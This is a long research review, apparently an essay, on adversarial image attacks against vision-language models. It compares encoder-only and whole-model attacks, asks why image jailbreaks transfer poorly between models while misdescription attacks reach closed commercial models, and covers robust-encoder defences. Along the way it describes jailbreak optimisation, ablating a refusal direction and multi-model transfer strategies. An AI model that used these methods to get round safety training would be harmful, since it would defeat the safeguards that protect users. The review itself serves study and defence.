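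These scores come from formulas rather than from people comparing pictures, but they make it likely that most of the changes were hard to notice. The scores are also only for images that changed a classification, not for the images that made LLaVA comply with forbidden requests. The high jailbreak rates in *Jailbreak in Pieces* and the small changes in *Unaligning Everything* therefore don't together show that nearly invisible changes produce jailbreaks 87% of the time.

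## Does the encoder or the language model decide whether an attack succeeds?

Encoder-only attacks on recent models almost always changed how a model described a picture, but rarely produced the description the attacker wanted. Such an attack can fail either because the image's embedding never gets close enough to its target, or because the language model still describes the original picture after receiving a well-matched embedding.

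If the encoder decides whether an attack succeeds, corrupting its output should be enough, and the damage should be similar whichever language model reads that output. If the language model decides, equally corrupted images should lead to different answers.

Both predictions are about differences between images or between models. For a single model and question, it makes little sense to choose between the encoder and the language model, because the projected vectors determine the probability of every reply through the language model's weights.

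"Equally corrupted" also needs a measure. Suppose the target embedding is (0, 0) and two altered images have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at a distance of 1 from the target. If the projection layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, the language model receives (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), so the second image is now twenty times closer to the target than the first. If the language model answered differently for these two images, that would show only that distance at the encoder was a poor measure of corruption.

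### The logit lens

A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's vector into token probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies that final conversion to a vector from an earlier layer. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, writes it as

π⁽ℓ⁾ = softmax( W · φ(h⁽ℓ⁾) )

where h⁽ℓ⁾ is the vector at layer ℓ, φ is the model's final normalisation step, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, explain the result as the answer the model would prefer if it stopped at that layer.

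In a simplified example without normalisation, each vector has two numbers, the first a score for "blue" and the second a score for "yellow". A vector of (2, 1) at layer 10 gives "blue" a probability of 73%, and a vector of (1, 3) at the last layer gives "yellow" 88%. The lens suggests that the model's prediction changed from "blue" halfway through to "yellow" by the end. But training fits W only to the last layer, so an early reading may be a poor guide to what later layers do with the vector.

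### Two hundred photographs and a coconut

In an October 2026 workshop paper, Arokiaraj and colleagues used the logit lens and concluded that an attack's success depends largely on the language model. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each of 200 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, as "A coconut." The target has three tokens: "A", "coconut" and the full stop. They limited the change to each pixel value to 16/255.

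The attack had two stages. The first used only the encoder, with no text prompt, to pull the image's representation towards the target. The second continued through the whole model, with teacher forcing on the target caption. The authors then sorted the images into three groups:

- 38 were susceptible: the loss in the encoder stage fell below 0.5, and the model mentioned a coconut when it generated freely.
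- 9 showed a gap: the loss in the encoder stage fell below 0.5, but the model did not mention a coconut.
- 153 were resistant: the loss in the encoder stage stayed at 0.5 or above.

The measurement at each layer is the rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 tokens, where rank 1 is the most probable. The first measurement is at the merger, Qwen's projection layer, and the last is at the final layer of the language model. A negative change means the attack moved "coconut" towards rank 1.

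| Group | Rank at merger after attack | Change from clean image | Rank at last layer after attack | Change from clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38) | 8,714 | −5,724 | 15,224 | −3,754 |
| Gap (9) | 10,258 | −2,274 | 17,172 | −3,232 |
| Resistant (50 of the 153) | 8,571 | −3,619 | 19,787 | +1,580 |

The authors believe that the attack corrupted the encoder's output by a similar amount in every image, and that the language model then amplified the corruption in susceptible images and suppressed it in resistant ones. In the resistant images, the change reversed sign around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

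They also trained a linear probe to distinguish susceptible images from resistant ones using their vectors at the merger. This classifier scored 0.858 on attacked images and 0.630 on clean ones, where 0.5 is chance.

Simple pixel statistics, such as measures of texture and fine detail, predicted the outcome poorly, with no reported correlation stronger than about −0.3. The subject of the photograph seemed to matter more. Between half and two thirds of the photographs of trucks and trains were susceptible, compared with none of those of birds and beds.

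### The encoder stage had already separated the images

These images are called resistant because their loss stayed high at the encoder stage, which means the attack had not reached its goal before the language model became involved. It is odd to describe them as corrupted to the same degree as the others.

Of the 47 images that passed the encoder stage, 38 (81%) made the model mention a coconut. We would expect a figure like this if the encoder decided the outcome, but the comparison is incomplete because the paper does not report how many of the 153 resistant images also made the model mention a coconut.

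The merger readings partly support the claim that the encoder corrupted susceptible and resistant images equally. After the attack, "coconut" had almost the same rank in both groups. But it had started further away in the susceptible images and moved 58% further, so the corruption was unequal if measured by movement rather than final rank.

The claim of amplification does not fit the table. In susceptible images, the change shrank by about a third between the merger and the last layer. It grew only in the gap group, whose images did not make the model mention a coconut.

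A fairer test would compare the susceptible group with the gap group, because both passed the encoder stage. If the language model separated them, their changes should be similar at the merger and different at the last layer. Instead, they differ more at the merger (−5,724 for the susceptible group and −2,274 for the gap group) than at the last layer (−3,754 and −3,232). Nine images are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't support the paper's account.

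The reversal in the resistant group is better evidence that the language model suppressed something. But a word at about rank 18,200 is already very unlikely, so it is unclear how a drop to about 19,800 affects the reply.

The merger comes before the language model, so if the probe can separate the groups there, the encoder's output already differs between them. The authors warn that the probe is partly circular, because they defined the groups by a loss computed from the same representation. The probe counts against their conclusion unless this circularity explains its score, in which case it is uninformative.

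They also acknowledge that they tested only one model and one target, and that all the layer readings are correlational. They had planned to test the cause of the reversal directly, but their software could not do so on this model.

### A rank of exactly 3,488

The paper also tries to explain the gap between teacher-forced loss and free generation, an example of exposure bias. Longer targets widen the gap. If every target token has a probability of 0.95, the average loss is only 0.05 per token at any length, but a model that samples its tokens would write a 3-token target in 86% of replies and a 30-token target in 21%. According to Arokiaraj and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues had seen the gap widen this way on LLaVA-13B.

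Arokiaraj and colleagues say they traced the gap to a single token. With "A" already in place, "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 images, before and after the attack. They call this an architectural constant of the model in this context, meaning that the permitted pixel changes cannot alter the language model's predictions at that point.

A measurement that ignored the image would also rank "coconut" 3,488th for every clean photograph. The photographs show trucks, birds, beds and much else, so it would be surprising if the rank were exactly the same for all of them. Testing a photograph of a coconut would settle the question. If the rank were still 3,488, the measurement could not depend on the image.

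The constant also conflicts with the low loss it should help to explain. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least 8.2. Even if the model were certain of the other two tokens, the average loss over the target would be at least 2.7, but the paper describes the teacher-forced loss as near zero. For the average to fall below 0.5, "coconut" would need a probability above 0.22, so at most three tokens could rank above it.

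The attack lowered the average probability of the first token, "A", by 0.25 to 0.33 in all three groups, so any improvement in the loss would have to come from the full stop.

Results on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, make a fixed barrier even less likely. The full method in *Attention Hijacking* produced the exact target reply in 88% of tests, with the same limit of 16/255 but different targets.

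The gap between loss and free generation exists, and averaging is enough to produce it. But this experiment gives little information about it, because the group named after the gap has only nine images, and the authors chose them by the loss in the encoder stage, not by the teacher-forced loss.

### Corrupting the encoder is enough to ruin an answer

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked only the CLIP encoder. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 to push the image's patch vectors away from their original direction, without aiming for a particular answer. They tested three models that combine this type of encoder with different language models. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other columns give percent accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

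| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 79.7 | 3.7 | 48.5 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 115.5 | 7.1 | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 119.2 | 6.5 | 75.6 | 37.6 |

The caption score fell by 94% or 95% on every model, so the choice of language model made almost no difference. Access to the language model would not have added much either. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest attack through the whole model reduced the caption score to 3.1, compared with 7.1 for the encoder-only attack, and took about five times as long. The whole-model attack had a clearer advantage on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, where it reduced accuracy from 37.1% to zero, compared with 10.1% for the encoder-only attack.

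Accuracy on VQAv2 fell much less than the caption score. Mei and colleagues suggest that the models pay more attention to the text when they answer questions and more to the image when they write captions, but average attention to image tokens differed only slightly between the two tasks (0.08 and 0.10). Guessing may explain more of the gap, because a model can get many short answers right without seeing the picture but needs to see it to write an accurate caption.

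Mei and colleagues also prove that the projection layer cannot block such an attack if it is linear and its smallest singular value σ, the least by which it can stretch any change, is above zero. With ΔV for the change in the encoder's vectors and ΔZ for the change after projection,

‖ΔZ‖ ≥ σ‖ΔV‖

The guarantee can be weak. In the earlier example with multipliers of 2 and 0.1, σ is 0.1, so the projection could shrink a change by 90%. The proof also covers only the language model's input, not its reply.

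In another of their tests, attacking only CLIP's summary vector lowered the caption score on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. An attack on the summary vector therefore also affects the patch vectors, but less strongly. This fits the suggestion that matching an image to a text rarely worked on LLaVA partly because the attacks matched the text to the summary vector, which LLaVA's language model never receives.

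All this supports the encoder answer, but only for attackers who want to cause errors rather than obtain a chosen reply.

### Identical encoder output, different replies

Jailbreaks gave nearly the opposite result. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that combined several encoders with several language models. The researchers optimised images with a teacher-forced loss on harmful answers. Every image worked on the model they had optimised it on, whether or not its language model was safety-trained. But the images generally failed on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model.

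Comparing two particular models comes close to testing the language model's role directly. Both started from identical weights, and the developers did not train the encoder in either, so any given image produced the same encoder vectors in both. They trained the first model's projection layer and language model together from the start, but for the second they trained the projection layer first and then both together. An image that jailbroke the first model did not work on the second.

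An attack image gradually became less effective as the model it was optimised on received more training. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on a model that had been through its training data once, and Claude 3 Opus rated the harmfulness of the model's replies at about 87.5%. After two more passes through the data, the same image produced a rating of about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

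The two models replied differently to the same encoder output, as we would expect if the language model decides whether an attack succeeds, but their projection layers also differed. The type of attack also matters. A teacher-forced image only has to work with one particular projection layer and language model, so its vectors need not resemble those of any real picture. If an embedding-matched image produced nearly the same vectors as a photograph of a bicycle, both models would probably describe a bicycle, because both were trained to use the same encoder's output. Shayegani and colleagues' embedding-matched images worked on two models with different language models, though more often on LLaVA than on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

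Carlini and colleagues provide the reverse comparison, in which the language models are similar but the components around them differ. They needed larger pixel changes to attack MiniGPT-4 than LLaVA, although both used Vicuna.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, say that an encoder-only attack succeeds only if the image changes the output of the victim's encoder and that change persists through the projection layer and the language model. As evidence that the second step can fail, they compared the 20% of patches that received the most attention in CLIP with the 20% that received the most in LLaVA while generating text. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, and it averaged 0.112. Two random sets would have about 4% of all patches in common and 36% in either, which gives 0.111. The patches with the most attention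 in the encoder were therefore no more likely than chance to be those with the most attention in the full model. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the result suggests why an encoder-only attack may use its limited perturbation on the wrong parts of the image.

### Models that turn pictures into discrete tokens

Some models have no CLIP-style encoder. Chameleon, the model with discrete image tokens that Rando and colleagues attacked, still has a trained image encoder, but this one learned by compressing pictures so that another network could rebuild them. The encoder produces a vector hᵢ for each position, and a quantiser replaces it with the number of the nearest entry eₖ in a codebook:

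qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖

Suppose the codebook contains only the values 0 and 1. Moving a vector from 0.30 to 0.49 has no effect, because both round to 0, but moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the result from 0 to 1. Rounding therefore erases some changes and magnifies others.

When Rando and colleagues optimised images to make the language model begin its answer with a bare "Sure", at most 18.8% of the harmful prompts succeeded. When the target opening also mentioned the subject of the request, about 70% did, with the image equally free to change. They also bypassed the image by subtracting a direction associated with refusal from the model's internal vectors. This succeeded on up to 81.3% of the prompts, compared with 72.5% for their best universal image. A change inside the language model is evidently enough for a jailbreak, but this doesn't explain why one image succeeds and another fails.

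In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked a later model that joins the image tokeniser UniTok to a version of LLaMA-2-7B. They changed a picture's pixels by at most 4/255 so that its vectors, before rounding, matched those of another picture. This attack did not use the language model, but it made the full model caption a photograph of a train as a panda. By attacking through the whole model, they also made it write sentences they had chosen. Both results come from a few examples.

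UniTok can also turn its tokens back into a picture, which shows what an attack has changed. After embedding matching, the rebuilt pictures were closer to the target picture. After an attack through a complete classifier, the rebuilt pictures still looked like the originals, and the classifier labelled them correctly even though it mislabelled the altered images. Embedding matching therefore changed the content that the tokeniser recorded, while the classifier attack mostly exploited how a later component processed the tokens. If the same holds when the later component is a language model, the encoder would mainly decide whether embedding matching succeeds, and the language model would mainly decide whether teacher forcing does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not report that test with a language model.

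In tests on two models that embed pictures and text together, the number of tokens an attack changed was a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Even failed attacks changed an average of 125 or 126 of a picture's 128 tokens.

Neither Chameleon nor UniTok shows what happens when a model has no trained image encoder, as with Gemma 4 12B. An attacker with the weights could still use teacher forcing, because the gradient reaches the pixels. Embedding matching would have to target the shallow layers that act as an implicit encoder, and the boundary between encoder and language model would depend on how they are defined.

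### Experiments that could separate the answers

Activation patching tests causes more directly than the logit lens. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some internal vectors from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to four model families, including LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. The study corrupts a picture's tokens with noise, restores one component at a time to its clean value, and measures the component's indirect effect:

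IE = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

Δ is the score of the correct token minus the score of an incorrect one. If Δ is 4 for the clean picture, −1 after corruption and 2 after the repair, repairing the component has recovered 3 of the 5 points that the corruption removed. An attacked picture could replace the noise.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching on unattacked pictures of things in unexpected colours, such as a blue banana. In most of their ten models, the blue banana changed the internal vectors about as much when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue". Arokiaraj and colleagues claimed a similar pattern for attacked images, but both results depend on using distance to measure the change.

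They then replaced all the vectors at a middle layer with those from a picture of an ordinary banana. This switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour in the original picture to the usual one, while replacing only the last token's vector switched at most 1%. In most of the models, replacing only the image tokens' vectors produced nearly the whole effect.

Zhang's results show why lens readings need such a check. When the model wrongly answered yes-or-no questions about objects in a picture, the lens still ranked the right answer first in at least one middle layer in 68% to 91% of cases. But copying in vectors from correctly answered examples changed at most one answer in 50 at any layer and position, so the signal the lens detected apparently did not control the reply. However, Zhang patched only one position at a time, and the banana results suggest that this is too little when the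 information is spread over many image tokens.

For the coconut experiment, a researcher could replace what layers 15 to 18 add to a resistant image's tokens with what they add to a susceptible image's tokens. If the model then mentioned a coconut, and a control replacement at other layers did not have this effect, layers 15 to 18 were probably suppressing the target. Replacing all the image tokens at the language model's input would not test this, because it is the same as showing the model the other picture.

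Swapping whole components would answer the broader question. Researchers would combine each of several encoders with each of several language models and train every projection layer in the same way. They would alter the images using the encoder alone and keep only those that came equally close to their targets. With two of each, the success rates might look like these invented figures:

| | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
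|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 80% | 78% |
| Encoder B | 30% | 32% |

Here the encoder accounts for nearly all the difference. If the columns differed instead of the rows, the language model would account for it. If encoder A did well only with language model 1 and encoder B only with language model 2, neither component alone would explain the results.

The models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied come close to this design, but their unrestricted images succeeded on every model they attacked, so there was no difference in success to explain. A tight perturbation budget might have revealed one. Experiments that replace a standard encoder with a hardened one usually keep the same language model.

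## Do white-box results carry over to models whose weights are closed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't compute gradients through those models. An attacker can still optimise an image on open models and test whether the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a closed model.

Some researchers value white-box attacks even without transfer, as a measure of worst-case behaviour. If any image makes a model misbehave, safety training has not removed the behaviour, regardless of who can find the image. Bailey and colleagues add two practical arguments. First, many products run on open models, whose weights an attacker can download, so the attack doesn't need to transfer. Second, a weakness in open models suggests a similar one in closed models, even if exposing it takes a different method. This second argument is a conjecture,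 but failed transfer can't refute it, because a closed model may be vulnerable to images that only someone with its weights, such as its developer, could compute.

Others care about what an outsider can do today. An attack that requires a model's weights poses little risk to a company deciding whether to let a closed model read pictures from the web. On this view, a white-box attack threatens closed models in practice only if it transfers.

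Claims about transfer often merge jailbreaks with misdescriptions, though the two have transferred very differently. In a misdescription, the model reports something that isn't there, such as a dog when the image shows a panda. The survey by Jain and colleagues counts 20 works on attacks against correctness and 21 on attacks against safety.

### Toxic text on three models from 2023

Qi and colleagues made images using each of their three models and tested them on the other two. The table gives the percentage of replies to RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective API rated toxic.

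| Image optimised on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every transferred image raised the rate of toxic replies, but by very different amounts. On LLaVA, an image made on LLaVA itself raised the rate from 9.2% to 52.3%. Images made on the other models raised it to 17.9% and 20.6%, which is only 20% and 26% of the white-box increase. An image made on MiniGPT-4 produced 86% of the white-box increase on InstructBLIP, but this is weak evidence about transfer to an unrelated model because the two share the same frozen language model, Vicuna, and the same type of vision encoder.

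The figures are also the best of several, because Qi and colleagues made images with three perturbation budgets and one with no limit, then reported the strongest result for each pair of models. An attacker who can try all four images on the target could also use whichever works best, but one with a single attempt could not count on these rates.

The test also measured how often a model continued provocative text in a toxic way, which is easier to cause than compliance with a harmful request. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the images increased toxicity on other models but don't count this as full transfer of a jailbreak. They add that Chen, Han and colleagues, in *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024), separately confirmed that these images and those by Bailey and colleagues transfer poorly.

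### Optimising on several models at once

An image that works on several models might exploit something they have in common, and so work on others too. Bailey and colleagues tested this with their specific-string attack, which succeeds only if the model writes the attacker's exact sentence. Images made on either LLaVA-13B or BLIP-2 alone never worked on the other. They then optimised one image on LLaVA-13B and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA-13B, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and none on BLIP-2, which they had not used to make it.

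They had even used BLIP-2 to choose which of several optimisation runs to report, a small advantage that a real attacker might not have. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, and they took this as a sign that more models might help. But the loss was still high. If it is an average per token, a value of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for each target token, and a ten-token target sentence would appear about once in ten trillion replies.

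Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised on three of their four models at a time and tested on all four. They say in the abstract that the attack transfers to unseen architectures, but the results give a different impression when the model left out is separated from the three used in the optimisation. The figures are percentages of SafeBench replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

| Model | Question alone | Used in the optimisation, one target phrase | Held out, one target phrase | Held out, varied phrases |
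|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 32.0–83.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9 | 45.0–81.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4 | 31.5–53.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 71.4–95.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 |

The images had a strong effect on every model used in the optimisation but almost none on held-out models, except LLaVA, which the authors describe as having comparatively weak safety training. The increase in unsafe replies on LLaVA is hard to interpret because the baseline used only the question, with no image. SafeBench's own image-text pairs, which nobody had optimised against LLaVA, produced unsafe replies 28.9% of the time, nearly as often as the transferred image. Pairing each question with an ordinary photograph would have shown how much of the increase came from the optimised pixels.

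### Thirty attacked models and a few exceptions

Schaeffer and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find transferable image jailbreaks. They attacked 30 open models one at a time, each combining one of three types of vision encoder with a language model from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral or Gemma family. They varied the starting image, used three sets of harmful requests, and did not limit how much the attack could change the image. Claude 3 Opus rated whether each reply was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, so nonsense did not count as a jailbreak.

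After these images failed on other models, the researchers optimised one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests that weren't used to optimise it, but failed on every model outside the group.

Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because an image has so many adjustable values, 786,432 in their case. Suppose, as a simplification, that jailbreaking one model meant satisfying 1,000 linear equations in the pixel values. Eight models would impose 8,000 equations and still leave more than 778,000 directions in which the image could vary freely. Nothing in the optimisation would favour a solution that also satisfied a ninth model's equations.

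The exceptions all involved close relatives of the attacked model. On three models that started from the same weights as the attacked one and trained on its data plus some more, the image raised the harmfulness rating from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Images also transferred only partially to later training checkpoints of one model. An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a white-box attack, except on the relative whose projection layer was trained separately first.

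Few outsiders have eight near-copies of a leading closed model. But when a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, the original model is still public.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They used one standard optimiser and lacked the computing resources to try more sophisticated attacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examine a 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues that reported successful transfer. That paper counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense could count. It also gave no success rates for ordinary images. The attack's success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own models without any attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests without an image, it wrote nearly the same harmful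 answer as in the paper.

### Why might text jailbreaks transfer when image jailbreaks don't?

Text attacks have transferred to closed models more successfully than image attacks. In 2023, strings that GCG had optimised on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, so keeping the weights secret did not by itself prevent transfer. Later work questioned how general this result was.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, whereas attacks on its internal vectors transfer only if two models arrange those vectors in a similar way. They begin with a network that computes an internal vector φ(x) from its input and multiplies it by weights w:

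f(x) = w · φ(x)

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal vectors. For example, one might represent an input as (3, 1) and have weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The other might store the same numbers in reverse order, as (1, 3), and have weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding (2, 0) to the internal vectors raises the first output to 5 and leaves the second at 3.

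If two networks are related by a random rotation of H-dimensional vectors, the average size of an attack's effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its size on the first. With 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2%, and the transferred effect is equally likely to go in the right or wrong direction.

Experiments on language models matched the prediction. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 continuous vectors to jailbreak one model, placed them in front of requests to other models that use vectors of the same length, and mostly saw no increase in harmful replies. Text suffixes transferred much better. They optimised each suffix on two of 16 vision-language models from the suite Schaeffer and colleagues used, without any image input, and tested it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the two used for optimisation,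 while sharing an encoder made little difference.

Applying the theory to images requires assuming that a picture acts as an internal disturbance. Pixels are input in the ordinary sense, and in the same paper, pixel attacks on image classifiers did transfer. Gupta and colleagues make the assumption because, for a language model with a separate image encoder, text is the native input and image vectors come from outside. The analogy is reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover it, because the proof adds the same vector to both networks, while two vision-language models given the same adversarial image each compute their own vectors from it.

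The authors also report that image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose vectors were closely aligned after the projection layer. This agrees with the exceptions among closely related models, but the two papers share two authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

### What commercial models say about altered pictures

Researchers report considerable success with their own misdescription attacks on commercial models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used several open encoders to match pictures to other pictures. They report that their method consistently outperformed earlier transferable attacks on both open and closed models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature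 Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.

In the published examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The attack was less successful with a waterbird image meant to be described as scissors, where the descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) includes an altered image of a camera that most models describe as a city street, although they disagree about where the street is and what is on it. Some replies also mention composite or distorted content, which might alert a careful user.

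A success rate therefore depends on how closely the description must match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) scores this similarity and, in one comparison, counts an attack as successful only if it scores at least 0.9. By this standard, four older attacks had a 0% success rate on six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini families. Their average similarity to the target was only between 0.02 and 0.06, so the strict threshold wasn't the main reason they failed. They evidently no longer worked on such models, if they ever had. However, the paper was introducing a new attack, so the researchers had less reason to get the best results from the old ones.

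The high rates on closed models seem surprising because the attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* used the encoder's weights but produced the intended description in fewer than half of the tests on every model. The judges and attacks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if the newer results hold up, the low rates were probably due more to the attack than to any resistance in the models.

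Most misdescription attacks alter one picture to resemble one other, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would work with many harmful requests. This harder goal could explain part of the difference in transfer. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) comes closer to that goal by using one pattern of changes for many source pictures. On pictures not used in the optimisation, it beat the best earlier method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. However, a pattern that works on many pictures may not work with many questions.

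None of these results shows a closed model answering a request it would otherwise refuse. *Mosaic* (2026) studies jailbreaks of closed commercial models, but it changes the wording of the request as well as the image, so it can't show how well changing the image alone would work on these models.

### Do shared encoders explain the difference?

On present evidence, attacks that make a model misdescribe an image transfer to closed models better than jailbreaks do. This may be because closed models contain encoders much like the public ones, so an image that misleads CLIP misleads them too. Jia and colleagues write that vision-language models may inherit the weaknesses of their encoders.

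A shared encoder is not enough for jailbreaks to transfer between models, since the images that Schaeffer and colleagues made usually failed even on models with the same encoder.

For misdescription, the explanation is difficult to test because developers don't publish the details of their closed models' encoders. The newer attacks can succeed without an exact copy of the encoder. Jia and colleagues optimised on several encoders together, including some trained without text, to find changes that would have the same effect on all of them. They also argue that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they matched only the summary vector for the whole image and ignored the patches.

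A better explanation may be that models learn to represent what pictures show in similar ways. Every useful vision-language model has to recognise dogs, whatever its encoder. If several encoders represent an altered picture of a panda as a dog, there is a fair chance that another encoder will too. But no ordinary picture means "comply with the next request", so models have had no common training that would make them represent that instruction alike. Bailey and colleagues similarly distinguished other attacks, which change the data in an image, from their own, which hides instructions.

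On this account, if an attack transfers and a closed model mistakes an altered beach photo for a picture of some forbidden object, the model should respond roughly as it would to a real picture of that object, and it may well refuse. A high misdescription rate therefore does not imply a high jailbreak rate, although a false description can do harm without a jailbreak, for example by misleading a shopping assistant.

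The number of adjustable pixels, which Schaeffer and colleagues offered as a reason for failed transfer, can't be the whole explanation either, because misdescription attacks also have hundreds of thousands of values to adjust. But these attacks restrict the search in other ways, including a perturbation budget, and Schaeffer and colleagues thought better constraints might produce jailbreaks that transfer.

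### A fairer comparison

Researchers could settle much of this by testing misdescription and jailbreaking on the same models. They would optimise a separate set of images for each, using the same open models and the same budget. They would then fix the images and prompts before testing them on current closed models that were not used to choose either. If they rewrote the prompts after seeing the replies, they could no longer tell how much the image had contributed.

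A test would also need to send each request to the model with no picture, with an ordinary photograph, and with random noise of the same strength as the attack. Tests of misdescription should also include the undisguised target picture. Tests of jailbreaks should count a reply as a success only if it provides the harmful help requested.

The test would need many replies. Suppose an ordinary photograph leads to 20 harmful replies out of 100, and a transferred image leads to 30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 1,000 replies for each image, the same percentages would be convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of about ten percentage points without any adversarial image, larger than some of the differences Niu and colleagues reported between conditions.

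A team with no attack of its own to promote should then repeat the test and record the model versions and dates, since companies can change a service without notice. A failed attack would still be ambiguous, because a separate filter might have blocked the image before it reached the model. The developer could rule this out by running the images on the model directly. It could also compute white-box images for the same model and compare the results, which would show how much of the model's weakness outsiders can exploit.

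## Would a more robust encoder remove the vulnerability?

A developer who finds images that jailbreak a model could leave the language model unchanged and train the image encoder so that small pixel changes affect its output much less. In tests on open models, encoders trained this way stopped attackers from using nearly invisible changes to make the model give a reply they had chosen. The encoders protected less well against larger changes, and they made the models worse at interpreting ordinary images.

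### One repair for several models

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo combine different language models with the same frozen CLIP encoder, so a single repaired encoder could protect both. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack on OpenFlamingo also works on LLaVA. The researchers altered photographs by at most 4/255 to ruin OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same photographs to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell from about 115 on the unaltered photographs to 25.5 on the altered ones.

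The repair also takes little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues further trained the encoder with two passes through ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Their method needs no labels or captions, so any large set of images would work. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining the projection layer or the language model.

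Swapping in a more robust encoder suits models that keep a public encoder frozen. In a jointly trained model like Qwen3-VL, a public replacement would not match the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest making the encoder more robust after such a model is fully trained, but their experiments cover only frozen encoders. The swap does not apply to models that have no encoder.

### Training against the worst nearby image

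The method is called adversarial fine-tuning, and it alternates between attacking the encoder and correcting it. With E₀ for the original encoder, E for the copy in training and x for a photograph, the loss is

L(x) = max ‖E(z) − E₀(x)‖²,  over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

First, PGD searches the images within ε of the photograph for the one whose embedding is furthest from the photograph's original embedding. Then the developer keeps that image fixed and adjusts the encoder's weights to move its embedding back toward the original one.

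Suppose the original encoder gives a photograph the embedding (1, 0), and the search finds an altered version with the embedding (0.2, 0.9). The squared distance between them is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. If an adjustment to the weights moves the altered version to (0.7, 0.3), the loss on that image falls to 0.18. But a different alteration may now be the one with the largest loss, so the search has to start again after every adjustment.

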